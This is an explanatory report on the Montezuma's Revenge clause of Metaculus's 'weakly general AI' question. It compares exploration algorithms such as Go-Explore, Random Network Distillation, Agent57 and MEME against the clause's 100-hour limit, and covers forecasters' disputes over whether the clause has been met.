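# The Montezuma's Revenge criterion in Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

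## What the question asks, and why it includes this game

The Montezuma's Revenge criterion is one of four tests in a long-running question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into a community forecast. The question asks when the first "weakly general" artificial intelligence will appear. To meet this criterion, a system must learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

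Anthony (2020) opened the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020 and set it to close on 1 January 2200. It is question 3479 on the site, and about 1,700 people had forecast on it by late October 2025. This report calls it the "weak-AGI question", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

### Four tests for one system

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the early wording. The question defines an AI system as "a single unified software system" that can meet four criteria, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

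- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize: a typed conversation in which judges cannot tell the program from a person.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600.
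- It learns Montezuma's Revenge and explores the 24 rooms within the time limit. This is the Montezuma clause.

The SAT criterion originally also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though other maths problems were allowed. Copies of the question from 2026 no longer include that limit, which was always going to be hard to meet for systems trained on a large part of the web. The wording of the Montezuma clause is the same in 2026 as it was in 2020.

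The unified-system requirement rules out meeting the list with four separate programs behind one menu. The system has to be integrated enough to explain how it reasoned about an SAT problem, for example, or to describe its progress and name objects on the screen while it plays. According to the question's text, this is meant more to exclude anything "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above" than to require introspection. A program that only plays Atari games therefore cannot settle the weak-AGI question, however well it plays, but it can show that the game test on its own is achievable.

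### The game

Robert Jaeger was 16 when he developed the original game, which Parker Brothers published for a range of home computers and consoles. The player steers an explorer called Panama Joe through an underground Aztec pyramid, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding skulls, snakes, laser gates and long falls. The full pyramid has 99 rooms. The version for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, is smaller. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) describes it as three levels of 24 rooms each. The number 24 in the clause suggests one level of this version, which is the one AI researchers use, though the clause mentions neither a console nor a level.

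*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) includes a map of the first level. Panama Joe starts at the top centre of the pyramid, and the level ends in the room at the bottom left. Some rooms are dark unless he has found a torch. He needs at least three of the level's four keys and has to save two until the third-to-last room, so a player who opens the wrong door early can get stuck much later.

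A player can finish the first level without entering every room. By Lintunen and Machado's count, the shortest route passes through 15 of the 24 rooms, so a program could finish the level and still be nine rooms short of what the clause requires. Entering the last room ends the level, so a player who wants to see all 24 in one pass has to leave that room until the end. The score is an even poorer guide to how many rooms a player has visited, because a player can earn points by collecting jewels and killing enemies without entering a new room.

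### Why trial and error gets stuck

Most programs that learn Atari games use reinforcement learning. They try actions and become more likely to repeat the ones that came before a reward, which here means game points. This works well when rewards come often, but in Montezuma's Revenge the first reward comes only after a long sequence of actions.

Panama Joe earns no points until he reaches a key in the first room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the moves: down a ladder, across to a pole, onto a platform, down another ladder, left past a skull with a well-timed jump, and up a third ladder. Lintunen and Machado put this at about 70 decisions. A bad fall or touching the skull kills him. After getting the key, he has to backtrack to open one of two doors.

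Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as a product:

p(key) = p(ladder 1) × p(rope) × p(ladder 2) × p(skull) × p(ladder 3)

If a random player had a one-in-ten chance at each of the five stages, it would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. More generally, when reaching a reward takes an exact sequence of N actions, the expected search time grows exponentially with N. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where each step offers two choices and the wrong one makes the player fall. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end, which is about a thousand for a cliff of ten steps and a million for a cliff of twenty.

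Reaching the key in the real game is easier than hitting one exact 70-step sequence, because many different sequences lead to it. Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward about once every half a million steps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives a similar figure for the key, once every few hundred thousand steps, and adds that a random player leaves the first room once every few million. The paper distinguishes between failing to explore and finding a reward too rarely to learn from it. A learning program that cannot reliably leave the first room may have the second problem, since even random actions sometimes reach the key.

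Standard learning programs scored very poorly on the game. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a run of A3C, a common method at the time, that scored 0 after more than 200 million frames (a frame is one screen image). The actions it chose most often led to death almost immediately. Lintunen and Machado list three other well-known methods, DQN, Rainbow and IQN, with a median score of 0 after the same amount of training.

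This record probably explains why the game is in the question, although the question's text gives no reason. Researchers had treated Atari games as a test of generality for years. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard software for such experiments, proposed them as a stepping stone towards programs that can handle many tasks without being tailored to each one. Montezuma's Revenge was notorious among these games because programs kept failing at it. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018) called it and another Atari game, Pitfall, a "grand challenge" for the field. The same article, published 14 months before the weak-AGI question opened, also announced a program that had beaten Montezuma's Revenge.

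### The clause, phrase by phrase

"Learn" is the least precise word in the clause. It presumably excludes a script written for this one game, but it doesn't limit what a system may know beforehand. The clause has never restricted maps, walkthroughs or videos of the game, although the SAT test once restricted past exams in the training data. The clause also does not address memorisation. The game is deterministic, so the same key presses always produce the same result, and a program could in principle memorise one long sequence. Researchers guard against this with sticky actions, a setting in which the emulator (the software that imitates the console) repeats the last action at random. Salimans and Chen's program scored 74,500 points under normal conditions and averaged 10,000 with sticky actions. The clause does not specify which condition applies.

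"Just visual inputs" means the picture on the screen. A program may not read the console's memory, which holds facts such as the current room number. Bellemare and colleagues did read the room number from memory, but only to record where their program had been, and a judge could do the same without breaking the rule. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* is a harder case. It used researcher-written code to recognise objects in the picture by matching them to templates, and its program was given a series of written commands to follow. The program consistently got out of the first room, with a mean score of 400. Its view of the game came from the screen, but a strict reader would reject it because people had done much of the interpreting and the commands were an extra input.

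"Standard controls" are a joystick and one button. The stick has eight directions and a centre position, each with or without the button, which makes 18 possible actions. The phrase is less clear about saved games. Salimans and Chen recorded their demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, and during training they started their program from points partway through the recording. Someone playing with a joystick and a console can't do either. A rewind function is hardly a standard control, although the clause doesn't explicitly ban it.

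"All 24 rooms" could mean rooms visited in a single game or across many. Bellemare and colleagues counted a room as known once their program had visited it at any point in training, so their totals built up over many games. That reading fits the clause fairly well, because the clause limits only total play. A sceptic could still insist on all 24 rooms in a single game, which is much harder. "Explore" is also ambiguous, since it might mean entering a room or finding what is in it.

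The time limit is the only part of the clause that can be calculated exactly. The Atari 2600 shows about 60 frames a second, or 216,000 an hour. Programs usually choose an action on every fourth frame and hold it for the next three.

| Game time | Frames | Decisions, one every fourth frame |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 108,000 | 27,000 |
| 1 hour | 216,000 | 54,000 |
| 100 hours | 21.6 million | 5.4 million |
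| About 926 hours | 200 million | 50 million |

Games in this research are usually capped at 30 minutes, so 100 hours allows 200 full-length games. If the "steps" in the random-play figures are decisions of this kind, a random player would pick up the first key about eleven times in those 100 hours and leave the first room perhaps once or twice.

The last row is the standard length of a training run, which is more than nine times the budget. The methods that scored 0 had that much play, and newer programs score far higher with the same amount. Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado presented in October 2026, reached a median of 5,108 points, against a human reference score of 4,753. But it also trained on 200 million frames, so its final score is no evidence of what it could do in 100 hours.

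The word "equivalent" matters because emulators can run much faster than a console and researchers can run many at once. The clause is most naturally read as counting game time. The researchers report that the A3C run that scored 0 took 72 hours, but this must be elapsed real time, because 200 million frames is about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The run was therefore over the limit in game time, though 72 hours is under it. Counting game time also helps slow programs, since one that pauses the game and thinks for a minute before each key press uses up no extra play.

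The clause ends with a reference to a "closely-related question", Metaculus question 486. The wording and outcome of that question have not been traced, so it does not help resolve the ambiguities above. Question 486 is easy to confuse with a later Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which sets a limit of 30 minutes. That is 1/200 of the time allowed in the weak-AGI question, so a system could meet the Montezuma clause with time to spare and still need far more than 30 minutes.

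### Who decides, and what the date means

Resolution is the ruling that a forecasting question's conditions have been met, and on what date. The weak-AGI question can resolve if someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, or if the system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it can meet them. Under the second route, a laboratory would not have to show anyone a game of Montezuma's Revenge, as long as its statement was credible.

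If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts, whom he chooses in good faith, decide by majority vote. This panel would have to settle any dispute that turned on the ambiguities in the clause.

The resolution date is the day on which a talk, paper, press release or other public report first described the system and its capabilities. The panel can rule in a later year, so old results stay relevant.

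Commenters on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, have complained that people misread the question. Its headline refers to weakly general AI, so readers quote the community's date as a forecast of general intelligence, when it is a forecast of these particular tests. One commenter put some of the blame on careless readers but thought that Metaculus and the forecasting community should do more to make headlines match the detailed criteria. The complaint is fair, as the Montezuma clause shows. An easier way to explore 24 rooms could bring the date forward even if AI had improved in no other way. The question could also stay open for months after the arrival of a system far more capable than the question's author had in mind, because nobody had tested that system on the game.

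## Early exploration programs and Go-Explore, 2016 to 2021

Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled in the first room because points came too rarely to learn from. From 2016 onwards, researchers got much further by adding an intrinsic reward, a bonus generated by the program rather than the game for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also began to report how many rooms their programs had visited, so their results can be compared with the Montezuma clause. By the end of 2018, one program had visited all 24 rooms of the first level and another, Go-Explore, had finished the whole game, but both took more play than the clause allows.

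### Rewarding unfamiliar screens

In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare and colleagues tied the bonus to how often the program had seen a screen before. Exact counts don't help, because a screen rarely repeats pixel for pixel. They used a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given everything the program has seen so far. If a screen has probability ρ before the model trains on it and ρ′ just afterwards, its "pseudo-count" is

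N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The formula comes from treating the two probabilities as N̂/n̂ and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), the fractions that ordinary counting would give for n̂ screens in total. N̂ is close to zero for a new screen, whose probability rises sharply relative to its starting value, and large for a familiar screen, whose probability hardly changes after one more look. The bonus is 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), or 0.5 for a new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

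After 50 million frames, or about 231 hours of play, the program with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, compared with two for the same program without it. Bellemare and colleagues ran five trials but reported the 15 rooms as a single result. They argued that the number of rooms visited was a good measure of ability because each room has its own traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* used the same measure a year later and reported 14 rooms for its own program. It also said that before 2016 no program had visited more than three rooms without being tailored to the game.

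*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* replaced the count with a prediction error. Two neural networks process each screen. The first has random, fixed weights and turns the screen into a list of numbers. The second trains to reproduce those numbers, and the bonus is the size of its error. The bonus is small for familiar screens because the second network has already trained on them.

Predicting the fixed network's arbitrary numbers avoids a problem with predicting what happens next. The network's output depends only on the current screen, so chance does not affect it. The researchers also tested a program that predicted what happens next, and it ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. With sticky actions, it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary, so the error stayed high and the bonus never ran out.

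Random Network Distillation consistently found more than half of the level's 24 rooms even when the researchers withheld the game's points, and one such run found 21. With points included, the best version often found 22. It probably missed the last two because opening doors early in the level earns points immediately, and the program only rarely happened to save two keys for the end.

One run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once. It was part of an experiment that lasted 1.6 billion frames, or about 7,400 hours of play, which is 74 times the limit in the clause. The program played from the screen, and the researchers used sticky actions. The paper came out in October 2018, 15 months before the weak-AGI question opened. A program could therefore already visit all 24 rooms when the question's author wrote the clause, and the open issue was how quickly one could do it.

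### How Go-Explore works

A group at Uber AI Labs thought that programs with intrinsic rewards were losing track of promising places. Stanley and Clune illustrate this with a program that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze by chance and explores all of it. By then it has used up the intrinsic reward on the path back west, so no reward leads it back to the unexplored half. They call this "detachment".

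*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a second problem, "derailment". Most learning programs mix random actions into everything they do. A distant room may take hundreds of precise moves to reach, and a few random ones can kill Panama Joe before he gets there.

Go-Explore keeps a list of the places it has found and returns to one of them before it tries anything new. The list is called the archive, and its entries are "cells". In the simpler version of the program, a cell is a shrunken screen of 11 by 8 grey pixels with eight levels of brightness, and all screens that look the same at that resolution share a cell. For each cell, the archive holds the button presses that led there, the score, and a saved copy of the emulator's state. At first it contains only the starting position. The exploration phase then repeats four steps:

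1. The program picks a cell at random, with better odds for cells that it has rarely chosen or seen.
2. It returns to that cell by loading the saved emulator state.
3. It takes 100 random actions, which is less than seven seconds of play. It repeats the previous action 95% of the time, so Panama Joe tends to keep going in one direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer moves, it keeps the new route and discards the old one.

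This phase uses no neural network. It produces recordings of button presses that work only if the game responds exactly the same way every time.

A second phase, which the researchers call "robustification", uses the recordings to train a network that can handle unexpected events. It uses Salimans and Chen's method, with Go-Explore's recordings in place of a human demonstration. Training starts near the end of a recording. Each time the network scores at least as well as the recording from that point, the starting point moves back a little, until the network can play from the beginning. The researchers added sticky actions and random delays at the start of the game. Only 40% of their attempts worked with a single recording, so they switched to ten recordings, each from a different exploration run, and all five attempts with these succeeded.

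### What domain knowledge added

The higher scores came from a version with domain knowledge, meaning facts about this particular game that the programmers supplied. Each of its cells combines Panama Joe's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where he found the keys he is holding. The researchers wrote code to work these out from the image. The code finds Panama Joe by looking for a pixel value that appears nowhere else on the screen, and it registers a change of room when his position suddenly shifts from one edge to the other.

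The domain-knowledge version also picks cells differently. Each cell has a weight of 1, plus 10 if the archive has no cell at the same spot with more keys. The program therefore keeps returning to positions where Panama Joe still has his keys, which Random Network Distillation rarely managed to keep. Stanley and Clune describe the domain knowledge as minimal, which seems fair for the coordinates, but the weight on keys is a real hint about how to finish the level.

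The table gives the 2019 results. Hours are game time, and the frame counts for level 1 are averages over the runs that solved it.

| | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration runs that solved level 1 | 57 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| Average rooms found, all levels together | 35 | 238 |
| Length of each exploration run | 1.2 billion frames (5,600 hours) | 600 million frames (2,800 hours) |
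| Play needed to solve level 1 | 640 million frames (2,960 hours) | 58 million frames (267 hours) |
| The same, if replaying routes instead of loading saved states | 33 billion frames (153,000 hours) | 1.5 billion frames (6,900 hours) |
| Second phase | 4.35 billion frames (20,100 hours) | 4.59 billion frames (21,300 hours) |
| Average score of the final networks | 43,763 | 666,474 |

The room totals add up rooms from every level, so a total of 35 doesn't prove that a run had seen all 24 rooms of level 1. The runs behind the figure of 238 solved 9.1 levels on average, so they had entered about ten levels, which contain roughly 240 rooms at 24 per level. They must have found nearly every room they could have, and any they missed were probably in the newest level.

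### How long it took to pass 24 rooms

Ecoffet and colleagues plot the number of rooms found against frames but don't state when it passed 24. Level 1 has only 24 rooms, and reaching the last one ends the level, so a run could not have reached all 24 much before solving level 1. They report that solving level 1 with domain knowledge took 58 million frames on average, or 267 hours. The total had almost certainly passed 24 by the time the runs had solved level 2, after 104 million frames or about 480 hours.

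The faster version of Go-Explore needed at least 2.7 times the play that the clause allows. The true figure may be higher because a run could finish level 1 without visiting every room. Once Go-Explore reached a new level, it cut the weight of every cell on the level below by a factor of ten, so it would have been slow to return to any rooms it had skipped in level 1.

One of the 50 runs might have solved level 1 within the clause's limit of 21.6 million frames, even though the average was higher. The paper's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 17 million frames across the runs, which would put the limit about two standard deviations below the average. But the paper doesn't identify such a run, and it might still have missed some rooms.

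The version without domain knowledge was much slower. Its successful runs needed about 2,960 hours to solve level 1, and 43 of the 100 runs never solved it.

The second phase makes these totals far larger. With domain knowledge, 58 million frames of exploration and 4.59 billion frames of training come to about 21,500 hours. That figure is too low, because each network learned from ten recordings, each from a separate run that had solved level 3. Those runs averaged 173 million frames. Counting all ten runs brings the total to about 6.3 billion frames, or 29,000 hours.

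### Objections and replies

On the day Go-Explore was announced in November 2018, the machine learning blogger Irpan objected that its headline score of two million depended on domain knowledge. Irpan also objected that the researchers had tested their networks only with random delays at the start of the game, while Random Network Distillation, the method they claimed to beat, had been tested with sticky actions throughout. Irpan expected extra training to fix this.

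Stanley and Clune first tested their existing networks with sticky actions, and the average scores of the two versions fell to 72,543 and 19,540, both still above the previous record of 11,347. They then retrained the networks with sticky actions and reported 281,264 points with domain knowledge and 33,836 without. The scores in the table are from 2019 and were also obtained with sticky actions.

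Irpan was more troubled by the saved states. Go-Explore could return directly to any place it had already found, while older methods had to get there by playing. Irpan accepted that "for some definition of the Montezuma's Revenge benchmark, the benchmark is solved", but had hoped for a method that would also work where earlier states cannot be restored. A search without randomness can settle on a plan that works only if nothing unexpected happens. Irpan's example is an archer who aims at a tiny bullseye because there was no wind in practice. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness, describing a program that learns to dash across a busy motorway instead of taking the bridge. This weakness did not cause trouble in Montezuma's Revenge, where the final networks without domain knowledge passed level 1 in 99.8% of tests with random disturbances.

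Stanley and Clune replied that the saved states were a convenience. The program could replay its recorded button presses instead, although loading a state let it solve the first level 45 times faster. They also argued that many real projects, in robotics for example, train in a simulator that people can rewind, so only the final product has to handle randomness. They conceded that they had not tried the harder version of the task, with randomness during training, and that Random Network Distillation still held the record on it.

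The distinction matters for any time limit because replaying the route to a cell uses up steps, while loading a saved state uses none. *TopoExplore* (2026), a later extension of Go-Explore, notes that if an episode lasts T steps and the replay takes ℓ of them, only T − ℓ are left for exploring.

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) gave the fuller reply in *First return, then explore*, which *Nature* published in revised form in 2021. It includes a version of Go-Explore that returns to cells by playing the game. A neural network receives the cells on a known route as goals, one at a time, and earns a reward for reaching each, until it gets to the cell from which it will explore. The researchers had Go-Explore explore with the network half of the time and with random actions the other half. The network found about four times as many new cells as random actions did, because once it had learned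 to get past an obstacle, it didn't have to rediscover how by chance.

This version averaged 97,728 points. It needs no saved states or second phase, and it can train with randomness from the start, so it answers most of Irpan's complaint. It still used the domain-knowledge cells. It is also unlikely to learn within the clause's limit of 100 hours of play. Ecoffet and colleagues say that returning by playing is less efficient than loading a state. In each round of training, the program gathers 128 decisions from each of about 250 copies of the game, so 100 hours would cover only about 170 rounds.

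Randomness remained a problem for other methods. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), which still measured progress by the number of rooms explored, found that the exploration method BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost immediately with sticky actions when given only its intrinsic reward. A modified version explored most of the rooms.

### Go-Explore against the clause

Whether Go-Explore "learned" the game depends on which phase a judge looks at. The exploration phase found the rooms, but it produced only recorded action sequences, and a single sticky action could make any of them fail. The second phase produced something much closer to a skill. With domain knowledge, networks trained on three levels solved 49.7 levels on average, though the later levels are nearly identical to the third.

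However, the second phase trains a network to score points, and Ecoffet and colleagues saw that this removed unnecessary moves such as trips into dead ends. Such training gives the network little incentive to visit all 24 rooms. The first phase explored everything, but without learning to play.

The version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge meets the demand for "just visual inputs" fairly easily. It works from downscaled screen images, and its final network takes only screen images as input. The domain-knowledge version uses hand-written code to interpret the images, so a strict judge could reject at least its exploration phase.

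The "standard controls" clause is a bigger problem, because both phases of the 2019 program load saved states. Replaying the recorded routes would satisfy the clause, but then the domain-knowledge version would need about 6,900 hours to solve level 1. The 2020 version that returns to earlier states by playing avoids this problem.

The domain-knowledge runs very probably found all 24 rooms if visits are added up over many attempts. There is no sign that any version visited all 24 in a single game.

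Go-Explore's published averages exceed the 100-hour limit. Even the most generous count comes to 267 hours. That count uses the version with domain knowledge, leaves out the time needed to return to saved states, ignores the second phase, and assumes that no rooms remained unexplored when level 1 was solved. The 2020 paper also reports that a trained network often passed 40 million points within 58 hours of continuous play, but that figure covers only a single long game. By then the program had already used about 11 billion frames, or 51,000 hours, for exploration and training.

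## Agent57 and the dispute over whether the clause was already met, 2020 to 2025

Ten weeks after the weak-AGI question opened, DeepMind announced Agent57, the first learning program to beat a human reference score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Montezuma's Revenge is one of those games, and the result later contributed to a dispute over whether AI had already met the Montezuma clause.

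DeepMind (2020) presented Montezuma's Revenge as one of four games on which earlier programs of this kind had consistently failed to score. This overstates their failure, since Random Network Distillation had averaged more than 11,000 points in 2018. Agent57 was the first single method to do well on every game. The best earlier methods had beaten the human score on 51 or 52 games and often learned nothing on the rest.

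### How Agent57 explores

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, started from an earlier program called Never Give Up and kept its intrinsic reward, which combines two kinds of novelty:

r_intrinsic = r_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor, r_episode, measures novelty within the current game. The program turns each screen into a short list of numbers that mostly reflects things its own actions can affect. It compares this list with the ten most similar ones in its memory of the game. The less the new list resembles those ten, the larger the reward. The memory starts each game empty and holds 30,000 entries, slightly more than the 27,000 decisions in a 30-minute game.

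The second factor, α, measures novelty over the whole of training. It is the prediction error from Random Network Distillation, scaled against its running average. The two limits in the formula let α multiply the reward by up to five but never shrink it. A room the program has visited in thousands of earlier games therefore still earns a bonus when Panama Joe enters it in a new one. With Random Network Distillation alone, that bonus would fade, and the program could stop going back to a promising place.

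Agent57 learns 32 policies (ways of playing) at the same time. Policy j tries to collect

r_j = r_game + β_j × r_intrinsic

where β_j runs from 0, for a policy that only wants points, to 0.3 for the most exploratory one. The policies also differ in how far ahead they look. The most exploratory policy discounts future rewards by 1% per decision, so it looks about 100 decisions ahead, or seven seconds of play. The greediest discounts by 0.01% and looks about 10,000 decisions ahead, or 11 minutes. Points are rare, so a policy that wants them has to be patient.

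A controller picks one policy at the start of each game. Half of the time it picks at random. Otherwise it takes each policy's average score over the last 160 games, adds a bonus for rarely tried policies, and picks the policy with the highest total. Only game points count towards the average, so the controller favours exploration only as far as exploration raises the score.

The last big change was to use one neural network to estimate future points and another to estimate future intrinsic rewards. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues show why with a toy problem, an empty room with a coin that ends the game when the player picks it up. A greedy policy should go straight for the coin, while an exploratory one should avoid it and visit every other square. A single network learned the two policies poorly as the intrinsic reward grew, and two networks did much better.

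### What Agent57 achieved on this game

Agent57 averaged 9,352 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about twice the human reference score but less than half the 19,094 averaged by Never Give Up, the program it was built on. Never Give Up's runs varied so much (±12,628) that the difference could be due to chance. The published scores are also slightly inflated because each is the best average reached at any point in training.

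Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 361,000 hours of play, to beat the human score on all 57 games. That often-quoted figure is for Skiing, the last game on which it did so. Montezuma's Revenge was among the last six, and Agent57 passed the human score on it only after 5 billion frames, or 23,000 hours, which is more than 230 times the limit in the clause. *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, a later DeepMind paper (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), reports that Agent57 was averaging 200 points in Montezuma's Revenge after one billion frames, or 4,630 hours.

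The Agent57 paper reports scores but no room counts. Its average score of 9,352 is not evidence that the program regularly saw the whole level. Stanley and Clune noted that the previous record holder, with an average of 11,347, had solved the first level in only one of ten tries. Agent57 may well have entered all 24 rooms at some point in tens of billions of frames, but that wouldn't show that it did so within the first 21.6 million.

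The human score is a weak standard for exploration. For most of the games, it seems to come from a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then made around 20 attempts of at most five minutes each. If the Montezuma's Revenge score came from the same procedure, the tester had five minutes per attempt and Agent57 had 30, so a higher score need not mean better exploration.

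The researchers also trained Agent57 from scratch on each of the 57 games, using the same algorithm and settings throughout. This produced 57 separate sets of networks, and the set that played Montezuma's Revenge could not play Pong. The separate training doesn't matter for the Montezuma clause alone, which covers one game, but it does matter for the unified-system requirement.

### A survey prediction with looser terms

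Agent57 did much better on a milestone from a different forecast. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI could "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game specific knowledge". The day after DeepMind's announcement, *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) discussed whether AI had reached this milestone.

Grace found that the human baseline seemed to come from professional testers, though probably not top players, and that Agent57 did not seem to use game-specific knowledge in any likely sense of the phrase. Agent57 had played only 57 of several hundred Atari games, but the creators of the test set had drawn 50 of those at random from a longer list, so its success suggested that the others were feasible too. Grace knew of no other problem with the result, but wanted to wait a few weeks in case one came up, and concluded that the task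 was "more likely than not" feasible.

The survey's terms were much easier to meet than the clause's. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, even if nobody had done it yet. It also set no limit on the amount of play, did not mention rooms, and allowed a separate program for each game. Agent57 could meet the survey's terms and still fall far short of the Montezuma clause.

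The median estimate in the survey was a 10% chance that the task would be feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. If Grace is right, it became feasible in 2020, earlier than the researchers had expected, although only about 20 people answered each version of the question.

### Learning from less play

Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind then rebuilt Agent57 to learn from less play. The new program, MEME, beat the human score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57 had needed.

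Much of the gain came from using each piece of experience more fully. Agent57 used experience to train only the policy that collected it, whereas MEME uses it to train all 16 of its policies and replays each sequence about six times. MEME also learns from its newest estimates of future reward, while Agent57 used an older copy for stability. To keep the estimates from diverging, MEME ignores an update if the new estimate has already drifted too far from the older copy and the update would push it further. In tests that removed one component at a time, removing this pair of changes reduced performance the most.

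On Montezuma's Revenge, MEME averaged 2,863 points after 200 million frames and 12,437 after a billion. With sticky actions, the figures were 2,890 and 9,429. MEME was below the human score at 200 million frames and had passed it by frame 390 million, so it needed between about 930 and 1,800 hours of play. That is far less than Agent57's 23,000 or more, but at least nine times the question's limit. The researchers had also tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including this one, and the totals exclude the play used for tuning. They report no room counts, and they say that MEME, like Agent57, is "separately trained on each game".

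Real-time speed was never the obstacle, because MEME's many copies of the game together produced about 13,000 frames a second, enough to get through the clause's 100 hours in under half an hour.

Other researchers gave their programs far less playing time, but on easier games. The usual test, Atari 100k, allows 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. One of the strongest programs on this test, described in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), beat the human score on 12 of the 26 games, which do not include Montezuma's Revenge. Kapturowski and colleagues complained that such a short limit encourages researchers to pick games where exploration is easy, and doubted that some games could be learned from scratch within it.

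The clause's limit of 21.6 million frames allows 54 times as much play as Atari 100k and about a ninth of the standard 200 million frames. Researchers had little reason to stop at that point and count rooms, which may be part of why no published result from these years is known to show all 24 rooms within the limit.

One program did work on this game with very little play. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, each describing one rule of the game, such as that touching a skull kills the player. The system combines their predictions of what happens next by multiplying them:

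p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

The weights θ are fitted to the play seen so far, and rules with very low weights are dropped. A planner then uses the combined model to look ahead and choose actions.

PoE-World started from a demonstration lasting less than a minute, in which the player scored nothing, and then practised for at most 3,000 steps, or a few minutes of play. It scored 100 points, the reward for getting the first key. It did the same in a rearranged version of the room for which it had no demonstration. PPO, a standard learning method, had 0 points after 20 million steps, or at least 93 hours of play.

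This is limited progress on the clause. PoE-World explored one room out of 24, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that it doesn't attempt efficient exploration. It also receives each frame as a list of objects with positions and speeds rather than as an image. Separate software produces that list, and the researchers had to adjust the software by hand for this game. A strict judge would say that this isn't "just visual inputs".

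### What forecasters expected

Forecasters on Metaculus expected much faster progress on this game. In early 2021 the site ran two questions on the highest score that a program without domain knowledge would reach. The first, Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), concerned January 2022, and its 42 forecasters gave a median of about 81,000. The second, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021), came a month later and concerned February 2023. Its 35 forecasters gave a median of 1.08 million and a 39% chance of a score above 1.5 million.

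Both questions resolved at 43,791, the score of Go-Explore without domain knowledge. The second question's scale started at that score, so the record apparently didn't change. The median forecast for 2023 was about 25 times too high, and both results were below the middle half of the forecast.

The forecasters may have assumed that programs without domain knowledge would soon catch up with the much higher-scoring Go-Explore networks that used it. Research instead pursued other goals. MEME's developers wanted the same ability from less play and had no particular interest in a record on one game. A commenter on another prediction market, *Will a single model achieve superhuman performance on all OpenAI gym environments*, made a similar point about unified systems. The commenter guessed that a laboratory could train one model to master a large set of environments that included this game, but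 doubted that any would bother.

The 30-minute version of the challenge also proved harder than forecasters had thought. At one point, Metaculus showed a median date of 27 July 2025 from 58 forecasters. By the time there were 62 forecasters, the estimate was nine months later, at 29 April 2026.

These errors were not all in the same direction, since the researchers in the 2016 survey had been too pessimistic. But that survey asked about a broad ability that a well-funded laboratory was pursuing. The Metaculus questions depended on somebody caring about one number for one game, and so does the Montezuma clause.

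### The dispute

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, disagreed over whether the clause had been met. When a user opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus estimate for the weak-AGI question was 18 October 2025. One trader wrote that "all tasks have been met except Turing and unification", and called the Turing test trivial and unification "somewhat subjective". Another replied that Montezuma's Revenge "is not solved to this degree". A third bet against the market because of the game and the unified-system requirement.

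Neither side of the exchange cited figures, but the published figures support the reply. Programs had beaten the game by 2018, but only with far more play than the clause allows. The market would not have settled the dispute, because its creator intended to resolve the market by personal judgement and the majority view of industry experts, regardless of results in the game.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an early 2025 essay by whybyfire, argues that the exact wording had stopped mattering. It accepts that the game test was still unmet as written, but holds that the weak-AGI question "seems resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 showed surprising generality. The essay bases its argument about the spirit of the test partly on a trial with a simplified platform game, where a computer-using agent got stuck on a ladder until a person explained the problem.

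This is a reasonable view of how far AI had come, but a poor guide to how the question should resolve. GPT-3 and Agent57 were two unconnected systems, so together they fail the unified-system requirement. A forecasting question also has to resolve by its written criteria, or forecasters who relied on those criteria will lose to those who went by a general impression of AI progress.

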